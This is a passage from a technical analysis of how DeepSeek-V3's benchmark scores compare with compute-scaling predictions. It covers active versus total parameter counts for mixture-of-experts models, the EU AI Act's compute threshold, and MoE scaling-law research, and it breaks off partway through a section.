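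The factor also depends on extrapolating the GPQA line beyond the data, which don't show that it would stay straight. The line reaches 57% at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 12 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the fit.

Anyone setting compute thresholds would like to know how much compute DeepSeek-V3's methods were worth, but the scores don't give a precise answer. The best estimate is that DeepSeek-V3 was 140 times as efficient as expected, but the scores support 36 or 3,000 times almost as well. A direct comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is safer. Llama used about 12 times as much compute and scored 51% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH Level 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored six points higher on GPQA Diamond, which could partly be luck because the test has only 198 questions. It also scored 20 points higher on MATH Level 5, a lead too large to be even partly luck.

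### Compared with leading developers

The lines above predict the score of an average developer's model, but by late 2024 forecasters had reason to expect better than average from DeepSeek. In the GPQA table, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are both about 14 points above the line, further than any other model. A forecaster who assumed the same advantage for DeepSeek-V3 would have predicted about 48% and missed by 9 points, a typical error for this data. On MATH Level 5, DeepSeek-V2.5 was 0.99 above the line in log-odds. Adding that to the forecast for DeepSeek-V3 gives 50%, which leaves a residual of 15 points.

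The track record was limited, though. DeepSeek built Coder-V2 from a partly trained DeepSeek-V2 and made V2.5 by merging descendants of the two, so the three models count as roughly one success. The company's first model, DeepSeek LLM 67B, scored 6 points below the GPQA line. An official with only a compute figure couldn't have made this adjustment.

The curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the top 2% of open-weight models provide a harder test. Extrapolating their figures for $10^{24}$ FLOP to DeepSeek-V3's compute, with the slopes of the average log-odds lines, gives about 46% on GPQA, 62% on MATH Level 5 and 65% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V3 scored 11, 3 and 11 points higher, even though the fits included data from after its release.

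That would make DeepSeek-V3 exceptional even among the best models for their compute, but the comparison is rough. The leaderboard behind those curves tests models differently from Epoch AI, and its GPQA score covers more than the Diamond questions. On MMLU-Pro, changing only how a model is asked to answer can shift its score by more than 11 points. A cautious reading is that DeepSeek-V3 performed at or above the level of the best open-weight models with similar compute.

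### A forecast made at release

The commentator who estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute at $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP when the model came out also forecast how good it would be, by comparing it with Llama 3 70B, which had used about as much compute. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and the commentator thought that a different balance of parameters and tokens would have produced a smarter model from similar compute. But DeepSeek-V3 also activates eight routed experts per token, where many mixture-of-experts models activated two, and research from earlier that year suggested that activating more was better. On balance, the commentator expected DeepSeek-V3 to be smarter than Llama 3 70B if DeepSeek had done the work well.

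DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3 70B by 19 points on GPQA Diamond and 43 on MATH Level 5. The scaling line alone would not have predicted a higher score on GPQA. Llama 3 70B is almost exactly on the line at 38%, and the line gives 34% for DeepSeek-V3, or 37% with the commentator's higher compute estimate. Knowing something about the architecture led to a better prediction than compute alone, at least about which model would score higher.

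However, the forecast deserves only modest credit. It set only a minimum score, so it would have been just as correct if DeepSeek-V3 had scored 40%. It was also made after DeepSeek had announced results that put the model ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most tests.

The commentator doubted that second comparison, arguing that models a little better than Llama 3 70B can post impressive benchmark results without seeming as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in use, and that it would be shocking if a model with 37 billion active parameters matched Claude. Later results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 leads the October 2024 Claude by two points on GPQA Diamond and, according to Epoch AI, by 65% to 57% on MATH Level 5. The two are within a point of each other on LiveBench, a broad collection of tasks. Claude leads by 52% to 48% on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, and by 41% to 19% on SimpleBench,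 which tests conceptual reasoning.

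## How the result changes when total parameters are counted

Counting all 671 billion parameters in the rule of six puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 18 times the figure for active parameters alone. The fitted lines slope upwards, so the higher compute figure raises the predicted score and shrinks the gap between it and the actual score. The lines also move, because some of the earlier models are mixture-of-experts models whose compute figures rise too.

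### Recounting the earlier models

A fit gives a fair comparison only if every compute figure in it was calculated the same way. Epoch AI used active parameters for the MoE models in its table. Switching only DeepSeek-V3 to total parameters would compare it against a line fitted using other models' active parameters.

Three of the 20 models with GPQA Diamond scores are known to be MoE models: Databricks' DBRX and two DeepSeek models.

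| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Active count (FLOP) | Total count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 36 billion | 132 billion | 12 trillion | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 8.1 trillion | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 10.2 trillion | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ |

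Fourteen of the other models are dense, so both counts give the same figure. The developers of the remaining three, GPT-4, Mistral Large and GLM-4, haven't disclosed the models' architectures, so the figures for those three stay the same for now.

### The new GPQA Diamond line

The recount raises the average log compute from 24.46 to 24.60 and leaves the average score at 33.15%. The new slope is

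$$b = \frac{91.48}{7.20} \approx 12.7 \text{ points per tenfold compute},$$

up from 10.8. DeepSeek-V3 is now at $\log_{10} C = 25.775$, so

$$\hat{y} = 33.15 + 12.7 \times (25.775 - 24.597) \approx 48.1\%.$$

The typical scatter falls from 8.4 points to 7.1, and the 95% interval is

$$48.1 \pm 2.10 \times 7.11 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{20} + 0.193} \approx 48.1 \pm 16.6,$$

or 31% to 65%. The measured score of 57% is 9 points above the prediction and well inside the interval. If the line were right, a miss at least this large would happen more than a quarter of the time. The compute-equivalent factor is about 5.

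The next table repeats the calculation for the alternative fits. Like the line above, they are new calculations from the published data.

| GPQA Diamond fit, total count | Prediction | 95% interval | Residual (points) | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all 20 models | 48% | 31–65% | +9 | 5 |
| Straight line, no guessed compute (17) | 52% | 34–69% | +5 | 2 |
| Straight line, no scores below chance (17) | 45% | 33–57% | +12 | 33 |
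| Straight line, at least $10^{24}$ FLOP (14) | 45% | 32–59% | +12 | 24 |
| Log-odds, all usable models (16) | 45% | 32–66% | +12 | 10 |
| Log-odds, no guessed compute (13) | 49% | 34–72% | +8 | 3 |

DeepSeek-V3 still beats every prediction based on total parameters, but by 5 to 12 points, compared with at least 20 for predictions based on active parameters. In the third row, the measured score is right at the upper edge of the interval, so it still looks somewhat surprising under one reasonable fit.

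### Is the total count the better one?

Counting total parameters shrinks DeepSeek-V3's residual almost entirely because it assigns the model 18 times as much compute. On the old line, with no other model recounted, that change raises DeepSeek-V3's predicted score from 34% to 47%. Recounting the other three models adds only one more point. The smaller residual isn't evidence that the total count is correct, because any overperforming model would look more ordinary if it were assigned that much more compute.

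A closer fit to the earlier models would be better evidence, and the total count appears to provide one. It explains 56% of the variation in the 20 GPQA scores, compared with 38% for the active count, which is a large improvement from changing three numbers.

All of it comes from DeepSeek. The two DeepSeek models were about 14 points above the old line, and they are only 3 points above the new one. DBRX went the other way. It was 3 points below the old line, an unremarkable distance, and it is 8 points below the new one. Recounting the developers one at a time separates the two effects:

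| Models on the total count | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| DBRX only | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 only | 59% |
| All three | 56% |

Stored parameters may contribute almost as much to a model's score as active ones, and DBRX may have been weak for other reasons. Or DeepSeek may have been good at training models, and the total count may just happen to place its models where high scores are normal. Using the total count improves the fit about as much as leaving out the two DeepSeek models. Without them, and with DBRX on the active count, the fit also explains 56% of the variation in the remaining scores. Putting DBRX on the total count lowers that to 53%.

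Comparing DBRX with DeepSeek-V2, released less than two months apart, supports the same conclusion. When only active parameters are counted, DBRX had 2.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2, yet it scored 30% and DeepSeek-V2 scored 42%. When total parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V2 had slightly more compute, so the new line correctly predicts that it would score higher. But the predicted gap is one point, and the actual gap was twelve. Neither count explains most of that gap, so other differences between the models must, such as their data or post-training.

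The total count works better in a comparison between two DeepSeek models. By the active count, DeepSeek-V2 used only a little more compute than the dense DeepSeek LLM 67B, but it scored 21 points higher. By the total count, it used 14 times as much, and the new line predicts 15 of those 21 points. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in skill, but DeepSeek's methods still improved between the two releases. The older model's below-chance score also makes the jump look bigger than it was.

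DBRX isn't strong evidence against the total count either. Its miss of 8 points is only slightly more than the typical scatter of 7, and a single model can underperform for many reasons. Epoch AI also tested two MoE models from Mistral, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 29% and 33%. They would have been a useful check, but the table has no compute estimate for either. The three recounted models come from only two developers, so these data can't separate an effect of total parameters from an effect of something else about DeepSeek's models.

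### Predicting beyond the largest model

Counting total parameters puts DeepSeek-V3 beyond every model in the fit, so the prediction now depends on the slope. Uncertainty about the slope adds 0.193 under the square root in the formula for the interval, where it previously added almost nothing.

The prediction extrapolates beyond the data by a modest factor of 1.6, and it doesn't depend on one model. Removing Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, lowers it by about a point. The difference in architecture is a bigger extrapolation. DBRX uses 27% of its parameters on each token and DeepSeek-V2 uses 9%, but DeepSeek-V3 uses under 6%. We can't use the earlier models to test how stored parameters should be counted at that ratio.

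The result is also uncertain because GPT-4's architecture is undisclosed. If GPT-4 is an MoE model, a consistent recount would have to use its total parameters too. If it stores, for example, six times as many parameters as it uses per token, its recounted compute would be about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, twice DeepSeek-V3's, with a score of only 33%. That would flatten the fitted line, lower the prediction for DeepSeek-V3 to 45%, and cut the explained variation from 56% to 45%. The factor of six is invented, but a forecaster using total parameters in December 2024 would have had to guess it. The same problem applies to Mistral Large and GLM-4.

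### MATH Level 5

Of the 12 models with MATH Level 5 scores, only DeepSeek-V2.5 is known to be an MoE model. Epoch AI counted 14.2 trillion training tokens for it. Counting all 236 billion of its parameters raises its training compute from $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

The log-odds line then predicts 47% for DeepSeek-V3, with a 95% interval of 14% to 83%. The measured 65% is 18 points higher, and the compute-equivalent factor is about 9. A straight line predicts 45%, with an interval of 11% to 80%. Both intervals are wide enough to contain almost any plausible score. This benchmark also can't help us decide between the counts, because the only recounted model comes from DeepSeek, the developer whose skill is in question.

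### MMLU-Pro and the counting rule of Mertens and colleagues

The MMLU-Pro regression already seems to use total parameters, since DeepSeek-V3 is listed in its data at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times parameters times tokens, with no separate rule for MoE models.

Putting the total count into their equation, with DeepSeek's developer term and the term for the period of its release, gives

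$$-21.10 + 0.789 \times 25.78 + 0.69 + 0.28 \approx 0.21.$$

This converts to a normalised score of 55% and a raw score of about 60%. DeepSeek reported 75.9%, so the residual is 16 points, or 0.79 in log-odds. The compute-equivalent factor is about 10, compared with about 180 when only active parameters are counted. Both calculations use the same equation, so the factor falls by exactly the ratio of total to active parameters.

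A rough 95% interval, based on the same spread between models as before, runs from 38% to 79%, and the measured score is inside it, near the top. Coefficients for other developers and smaller groups of models give predictions between 59% and 68%, and factors between 3 and 54.

Using total parameters is more consistent than using active parameters, because DeepSeek-V3's compute is then calculated by the rule apparently used in the regression. Both calculations benefit from hindsight.

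The appendix also breaks down the difference between DeepSeek-V3's score and that of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period. The figures are inconsistent, so they don't reliably show how far DeepSeek-V3 departed from expectations. The four parts are +1.5 for compute, +0.7 for the period, −0.3 for the developer and −0.7 for the individual model. These sum to 1.2 in log-odds, but the stated total is 2.5. After normalisation, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The 2.5 may be a copying error, because it also appears in a parallel table for GPT-4.5, where it is correct.

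The main regression coefficients give +1.5, +0.7, −0.3 and −0.1, which do add up to 1.8. The small last term means DeepSeek-V3 beat the prediction based on its total parameter count by about as much as Llama 2 70B had beaten its own. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 was good but not unprecedented.

How parameters are counted also affects the paper's conclusions. Mertens and colleagues find that compute remains the main source of progress at the frontier even when they exclude the closed models whose sizes they had to guess. In that analysis, DeepSeek-V3 is the top model at the end of the period. Compute accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 gained since Llama 2 70B when total parameters are counted, but it would account for only 0.5 if active parameters were counted with the same coefficients. Better methods would then account for most of the rest.

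The same applies to their ranking of developers. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, the lowest figure among the ten major developers. Microsoft's was about 60 times. DeepSeek's low position is odd for a company known for efficient training. Part of the reason is probably that the compute counted for its models includes operations that were never performed.

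### The three benchmarks together

Using the log-odds line for each benchmark, as in the main results for the active count, the total count gives:

| Benchmark | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured | Residual (points) | Residual (log-odds) | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 45% | 32–66% | 57% | +12 | 0.73 | 10 |
| MATH Level 5 | 47% | 14–83% | 65% | +18 | 0.74 | 9 |
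| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 38–79% (rough) | 75.9% | +16 | 0.79 | 10 |

The three factors agree closely, but this is partly luck, since alternative fits for GPQA Diamond alone give factors from 2 to 33. The residuals are about half as large in log-odds as they were with the active count. DeepSeek-V3 did better than predicted on all three benchmarks with either parameter count, but with the total count, earlier models often beat their predictions by a similar margin.

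### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds this threshold only if total parameters are counted. The total count would also put DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and DeepSeek-V2.5 over the threshold and leave DBRX just under it. All five models are well below it by the active count.

The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to calculate training compute by counting the operations in each forward and backward pass and multiplying by the number of passes. The annex doesn't mention mixture-of-experts models by name, but an expert that doesn't run on a token performs no operations for it, so the rule leads to the active parameter count. The annex also gives the formula $C \approx 6PD$, where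 $P$ is the total number of parameters, but only for some large dense models, in which total and active parameters are the same. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend using the active count.

The guidelines also allow a provider to estimate compute without using parameters, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation. At the measured training speed, this method gave $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training. Even if the chips had run at 100% of their 16-bit peak for all 2.788 million GPU-hours, the result would be $9.9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and DeepSeek-V3 is far enough below the threshold that this margin doesn't matter.

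But the legal definition covers more than pre-training. A provider must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples it later discarded. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on text from an R1-series model, so the compute used to generate that text would count. The compute used to train the R1-series model would be excluded, because the guidelines don't count the training of parent models used in distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They also exclude exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from the research.

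DeepSeek hasn't said how much text it generated with the R1-series model. The final run took about $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, including attention and the later training stages, which leaves $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP before the threshold. If the R1-series model was the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating each token took about $2 \times 37 \times 10^{9} = 7.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, ignoring attention. Reaching the threshold would then have required generating about 80 trillion tokens, more than five times the number in pre-training.

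The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, and the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Commission can still apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact warrant them. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 would be below that level whether active or total parameters are counted.

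The active count is the right one for the legal question, which is about operations, but it also makes DeepSeek-V3 look suspicious under the check that Erben and colleagues propose for models that outperform their declared compute. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the measured scores are above the 95% intervals for the active count and inside those for the total count. An official who ran the check with active parameters could therefore suspect DeepSeek of hiding compute when the main cause might be the model's architecture. Recording both parameter counts would show the official how much the result depends on the choice, with no extra work for a developer who knows both numbers.

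## What mixture-of-experts experiments say about the right count

Comparing DBRX with the DeepSeek models can't show how much stored parameters help, because the models differ in too many other ways. Several research groups have run cleaner tests by training many small models on the same data, holding compute fixed while varying the number of experts. Most of these experiments measure loss instead of benchmark scores, and all the models are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

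### Finding the equivalent dense model

Suppose a team trains dense models at several levels of compute and fits a curve to their losses. It then trains an MoE model with $10^{20}$ FLOP, counting only active parameters, and gets a loss that the dense curve reaches at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The MoE model therefore matches a dense model trained with three times the compute. If both train on the same number of tokens, then by $C \approx 6ND$ the equivalent dense model has three times as many parameters as the MoE model activates.

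For the same number of training tokens, the dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 should have more than its 37 billion active parameters but fewer than its 671 billion total parameters. The active count is too low because adding experts lowers the loss without changing that count. The total count is too high because it treats every expert as if it worked on every token. In DeepSeek-V3, a token reaches only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so the average routed expert trained on about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion tokens. A token also can't use what an expert learned unless the router sends it to that expert.

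### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, call the ratio in the example efficiency leverage:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}} \quad \text{at equal loss.}$$

The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main series, each token used two routed experts and one shared expert. The researchers raised the number of routed experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the operations per token constant. Adding experts lowered the loss at every compute budget from $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. In another series, they split the experts into a larger number of smaller ones, which lowered the loss up to a point and then raised it.

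With their fitted constants, and leaving out one negligible term, the formula is

$$EL = (A + 0.0163)^{p}, \qquad p = 1.23 - 0.0761 \log_{10} C - 0.117 \log_2 G + 0.0167 (\log_2 G)^2.$$

$A$ is the activation ratio, the share of experts that run on each token. $G$ is the granularity, which is twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, so smaller experts have a higher $G$. The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but the ones used here reproduce its main example, a leverage of just over 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP with $A$ = 3.1% and $G$ = 12.

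The exponent $p$ is negative, so leverage rises as the activation ratio falls. Leverage also rises with compute, because $p$ becomes more negative as $C$ grows. The constant 0.0163 limits the gain from very low ratios. For a layout like DeepSeek-V3's at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, doubling the number of experts would raise leverage by about a quarter and almost double the total parameter count.

Tian and colleagues then tested the formula on a larger pair of models. They compared Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and activates 0.85 billion, with a dense model of 6.1 billion, training both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, although the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0. The dense model had about 7 times as many active parameters, so the leverage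 was about 7. The formula gives 6.5 at Ling-mini-beta's compute of roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is a good prediction for a run with about eight times the compute of the largest ones in the series.

### Does the advantage grow with scale?

DeepSeek-V3 used far more compute than any of these models, so its dense equivalent depends heavily on whether leverage keeps growing. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that MoE models lose their advantage beyond a certain size. But they trained every model on the same fixed dataset, which Tian and colleagues argue left the MoE models undertrained.

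Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, provide evidence for that explanation. They trained over 280 dense and MoE models with up to 5 billion total parameters and fitted the law

$$L = \frac{u_E}{N_a^{v_E}} + \frac{w_E}{D^{z_E}} + L_{\min},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N_a$ the number of active parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $L_{\min}$ a floor that no model can beat. The subscript $E$ marks the four quantities that depend on the number of experts. Two of them are exponents, so more experts can change how fast the loss falls with scale as well as how low it is. The compute saved by using an MoE model grew with both the budget and the number of experts.

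The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. For $10^{22}$ FLOP, the best dense model would have 18.8 billion parameters and train on 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts would activate 12.2 billion parameters and train on 137 billion tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues showed with models of 1.1 billion parameters that an MoE model can beat a dense one with the same total parameters and the same training compute, because it uses less compute per token and can therefore train on more tokens. The total parameter count is a sensible upper limit on the size of the equivalent dense model only when both models train on the same number of tokens.

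Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, reach a different answer on growth. This team, at Tencent, ran 446 experiments. The main part of its law is

$$L \approx \frac{38.1}{N^{0.238}} + \frac{31.1}{N_a^{0.238}} + \frac{27{,}129}{D^{0.469}} + 1.82,$$

where $N$ is now the total number of parameters. For a dense model, $N$ and $N_a$ are equal. On the same tokens, a dense model with $X$ parameters therefore has the same loss when

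$$\frac{69.1}{X^{0.238}} = \frac{38.1}{N^{0.238}} + \frac{31.1}{N_a^{0.238}}.$$

Both size terms have the same exponent, so $X/N_a$ depends only on the ratio of total to active parameters. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18, the dense equivalent is 3.8 times the active size.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026), a theoretical paper, also points towards a constant advantage. It derives an upper bound on a model's error from three sources: too few parameters, too little data, and the many ways a router could assign tokens. In the resulting scaling laws, the error falls at the same rate as a dense model's if size is measured in active parameters, and extra experts mainly change the constants. If training worked like that, leverage would stop growing. But this is a worst-case bound, which a real model can beat, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls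 it a conservative baseline, so it doesn't contradict the growth that the two teams measured.

Ling-mini-beta is the best evidence for at least some growth. The Tencent law predicts that it would match a dense model with 3.4 billion parameters, but it matched one with 6.1 billion. The two teams used different data and recipes, so scale may not explain all of the difference.

### The best share of active parameters

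The papers also seem to disagree about what share of its parameters a model should activate. Tian and colleagues got the lowest loss at the lowest activation ratio they tried, 0.8%. Zhao, Fu and colleagues calculate that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 should activate 22% of its parameters, four times the share DeepSeek-V3 activates.

One team fixed the operations per token, so extra experts added capacity without adding compute. The other fixed the total size, so activating more parameters took more compute, which the 22% figure doesn't account for. Zhao, Fu and colleagues also give a practical optimum, the point at which activating another 1% of the parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.005. That point is 5%, close to DeepSeek-V3's 5.5%.

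For *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained over 670 MoE models with up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Each model had 288 experts and used eight per token, so the team could raise the ratio of total to active parameters only by giving experts a larger share of the active parameters and attention and dense layers a smaller one. Loss was nearly flat for ratios between 18 and 25, and DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18 is at the low end of that range.

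This result is a reason to be cautious about any formula based only on total and active parameters. A model with a total-to-active ratio of 25 has nearly 40% more parameters than one with a ratio of 18 and the same active size, but the extra parameters barely helped when attention was reduced to make room for them.

### DeepSeek-V3's dense equivalent

The formula from Tian and colleagues is the easiest to apply because it compares MoE models with dense ones directly. In each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3, 9 of 257 experts run on a token, so $A$ = 3.5%. The model's width is 7,168 and each expert's is 2,048, so $G$ = 7. Both values are within the range that the team tested. At $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP,

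$$p = 1.23 - 0.0761 \times 24.52 - 0.117 \times 2.81 + 0.0167 \times 2.81^2 \approx -0.83,$$

$$EL = (0.035 + 0.0163)^{-0.83} \approx 12.$$

DeepSeek-V3 would then be equivalent to a dense model with about 440 billion parameters, slightly larger than Llama 3.1 405B.

The main weakness of this estimate is how far it extrapolates in compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about 5,500 times as much as the largest runs in the series and about 650 times as much as Ling-mini-beta. A leverage of 12 is also higher than most values the team observed, which were usually below 10. At the largest tested budgets, the same layout has a leverage of only about 5, which would make the dense equivalent 185 billion parameters.

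The growth can't continue at this rate indefinitely. At about $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the formula would give this layout a leverage of 18, making it as good as a dense model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token. With more compute, it would be better than that dense model trained on the same number of tokens, which is hard to believe.

The Tencent law gives 142 billion, but this is also an extrapolation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues checked the law on models with up to 9 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 exceeds those limits by factors of 75 and 148. They also fitted it only to MoE models. The full law includes a term that penalises models for activating a large share of their parameters. This penalty makes no sense for a dense model, which activates all of them, so the calculation leaves the term out. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3 but not to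 the dense model would lower the estimate to about 115 billion.

The law from Ludziejewski and colleagues is a poor match for DeepSeek-V3 because their models sent each token to a single expert and had far fewer experts.

### The geometric-mean rule

A common rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the two parameter counts:

$$\sqrt{37 \times 671} \approx 158 \text{ billion}.$$

With 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule's parameter count gives $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That count is exactly halfway between the active and total counts on a logarithmic scale. The rule has no clear origin, and it ignores the amount of compute, the size of the experts and everything else about the architecture.

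A published variant applies the discount only to the experts. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) multiplies their parameters by $\sqrt{k/E}$, where $k$ of the $E$ experts run on each token, and counts everything else in full. If a model consisted entirely of experts, this would be the same as the geometric mean. DeepSeek-V3's routed experts hold about 654 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 17 billion, so the variant gives

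$$17 + 654 \times \sqrt{8/256} \approx 133 \text{ billion}.$$

The paper justifies the square root by intuition, not by an experiment.

Two pairs of models provide a rough test of the geometric-mean rule. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model, has 16 billion parameters and activates 2.8 billion of them. The rule gives a dense equivalent of 6.7 billion parameters, and Tian and colleagues describe the model's performance as comparable to that of a dense model with 7 billion. For Ling-mini-beta, the rule gives 3.9 billion, well below the 6.1 billion of the dense model it matched.

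The table lists the estimates for DeepSeek-V3, all of them new calculations:

| Method | Equivalent dense parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Active count | 37 billion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Square-root discount on experts | 133 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Zhao, Fu and colleagues, size terms | 142 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Geometric mean | 158 billion | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
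| Tian and colleagues, leverage at largest tested budgets | 185 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Ling-mini-beta's measured ratio | 264 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Tian and colleagues, leverage at DeepSeek-V3's compute | 440 billion | $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Total count | 671 billion | $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

The geometric mean is a reasonable working figure for DeepSeek-V3 because it agrees with two estimates based on experiments. If it is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high, because the evidence for growth with scale suggests a higher figure.

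Using it in the benchmark fits means recounting every known MoE model among the earlier ones in the same way. The log-odds lines then give these predictions:

| Benchmark | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 39% | 30–58% | 57% | +18 |
| MATH Level 5 | 36% | 10–74% | 65% | +29 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49% | 30–70% (rough) | 75.9% | +27 |

The MMLU-Pro prediction is somewhat too low because its regression seems to use total parameters for the other MoE models. The measured GPQA Diamond score is barely inside the interval. DeepSeek-V3 still looks unusually good, but less so than when only its active parameters are counted.

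### Recall and reasoning

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that extra experts help much more with recall than with reasoning. Using a single dense equivalent for every kind of question ignores this difference.

In one experiment, the researchers had models memorise phone books of invented names and numbers, and recorded the largest phone book on which each model answered more than 90% of queries correctly. MoE models did as well as dense models with the same total parameters, and one with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. In another experiment, models had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

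The researchers also proved a version of this result for models with a single layer. Some problems about networks need a layer of a certain width and cannot be solved by any number of narrower experts. Memorising is different because the router can divide the facts among the experts, so each expert has to store only its own share.

The same pattern appeared when Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on factual questions followed total parameters. On mathematics tests, including MATH, MoE models did worse than dense models with the same total parameters, and active parameters mattered more. The larger MoE models also had a wider gap between their scores on mathematics problems they had trained on and on new ones, which suggests they had memorised more.

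When Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal loss instead of equal size, the MoE models were better at factual questions and about level at reasoning. Ling-mini-beta and its dense rival allow a similar comparison on a larger scale, since their losses were almost the same:

| Benchmark | Dense, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.7 | 24.0 |
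| GPQA | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| Professional knowledge, average | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| Mathematics, average | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |

The MoE model's lead was larger in mathematics than in professional knowledge, the opposite of what the 2024 experiments suggest. Its 12-point deficit on BIG-Bench Hard fits those experiments much better. This comparison can't settle the question, because it covers only one pair of models and both GPQA scores are close to chance. But it does show that an MoE model with very few active parameters can do relatively well on competition mathematics.

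The 2026 experiments don't help here because Wan and colleagues measured only loss. They leave open whether the architecture with the lowest loss also does best on benchmarks.

If the 2024 pattern holds at DeepSeek-V3's scale, each benchmark needs its own parameter count. MATH Level 5 depends mostly on reasoning, so its count would be close to the active count. The prediction would stay near 27%, and the extra experts would explain little of the 38-point gap. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro need both specialist facts and several steps of reasoning, so their counts would be closer to the total, and the extra experts could explain a good part of those gaps. If Ling-mini-beta is the better guide, a single leverage of around 7 would apply to both kinds of test.

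DeepSeek-V3's scores don't follow the 2024 pattern. It stores more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but activates less than a tenth as many, so under that pattern it would lead on knowledge and trail in mathematics. Instead, it led by 6 points on GPQA Diamond and by 20 on MATH Level 5. The number of experts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its mathematics score.

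## Why the model scored above the prediction

Extra experts can explain part of DeepSeek-V3's lead over the fitted lines, but probably little of its lead in mathematics. Other possible causes are general progress since the earlier models, DeepSeek's skill as a developer, the training data, the text from DeepSeek-R1, and training aimed at the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Several of these overlap, so we can't add up their effects. We calculated the sizes of these effects from published figures, except where we credit a source.

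### Splitting the MMLU-Pro gap

The MMLU-Pro regression is the easiest place to start, because Mertens and colleagues gave it separate terms for release period and developer. Take a model with DeepSeek-V3's active count that came from a small developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023. Its expected log-odds are

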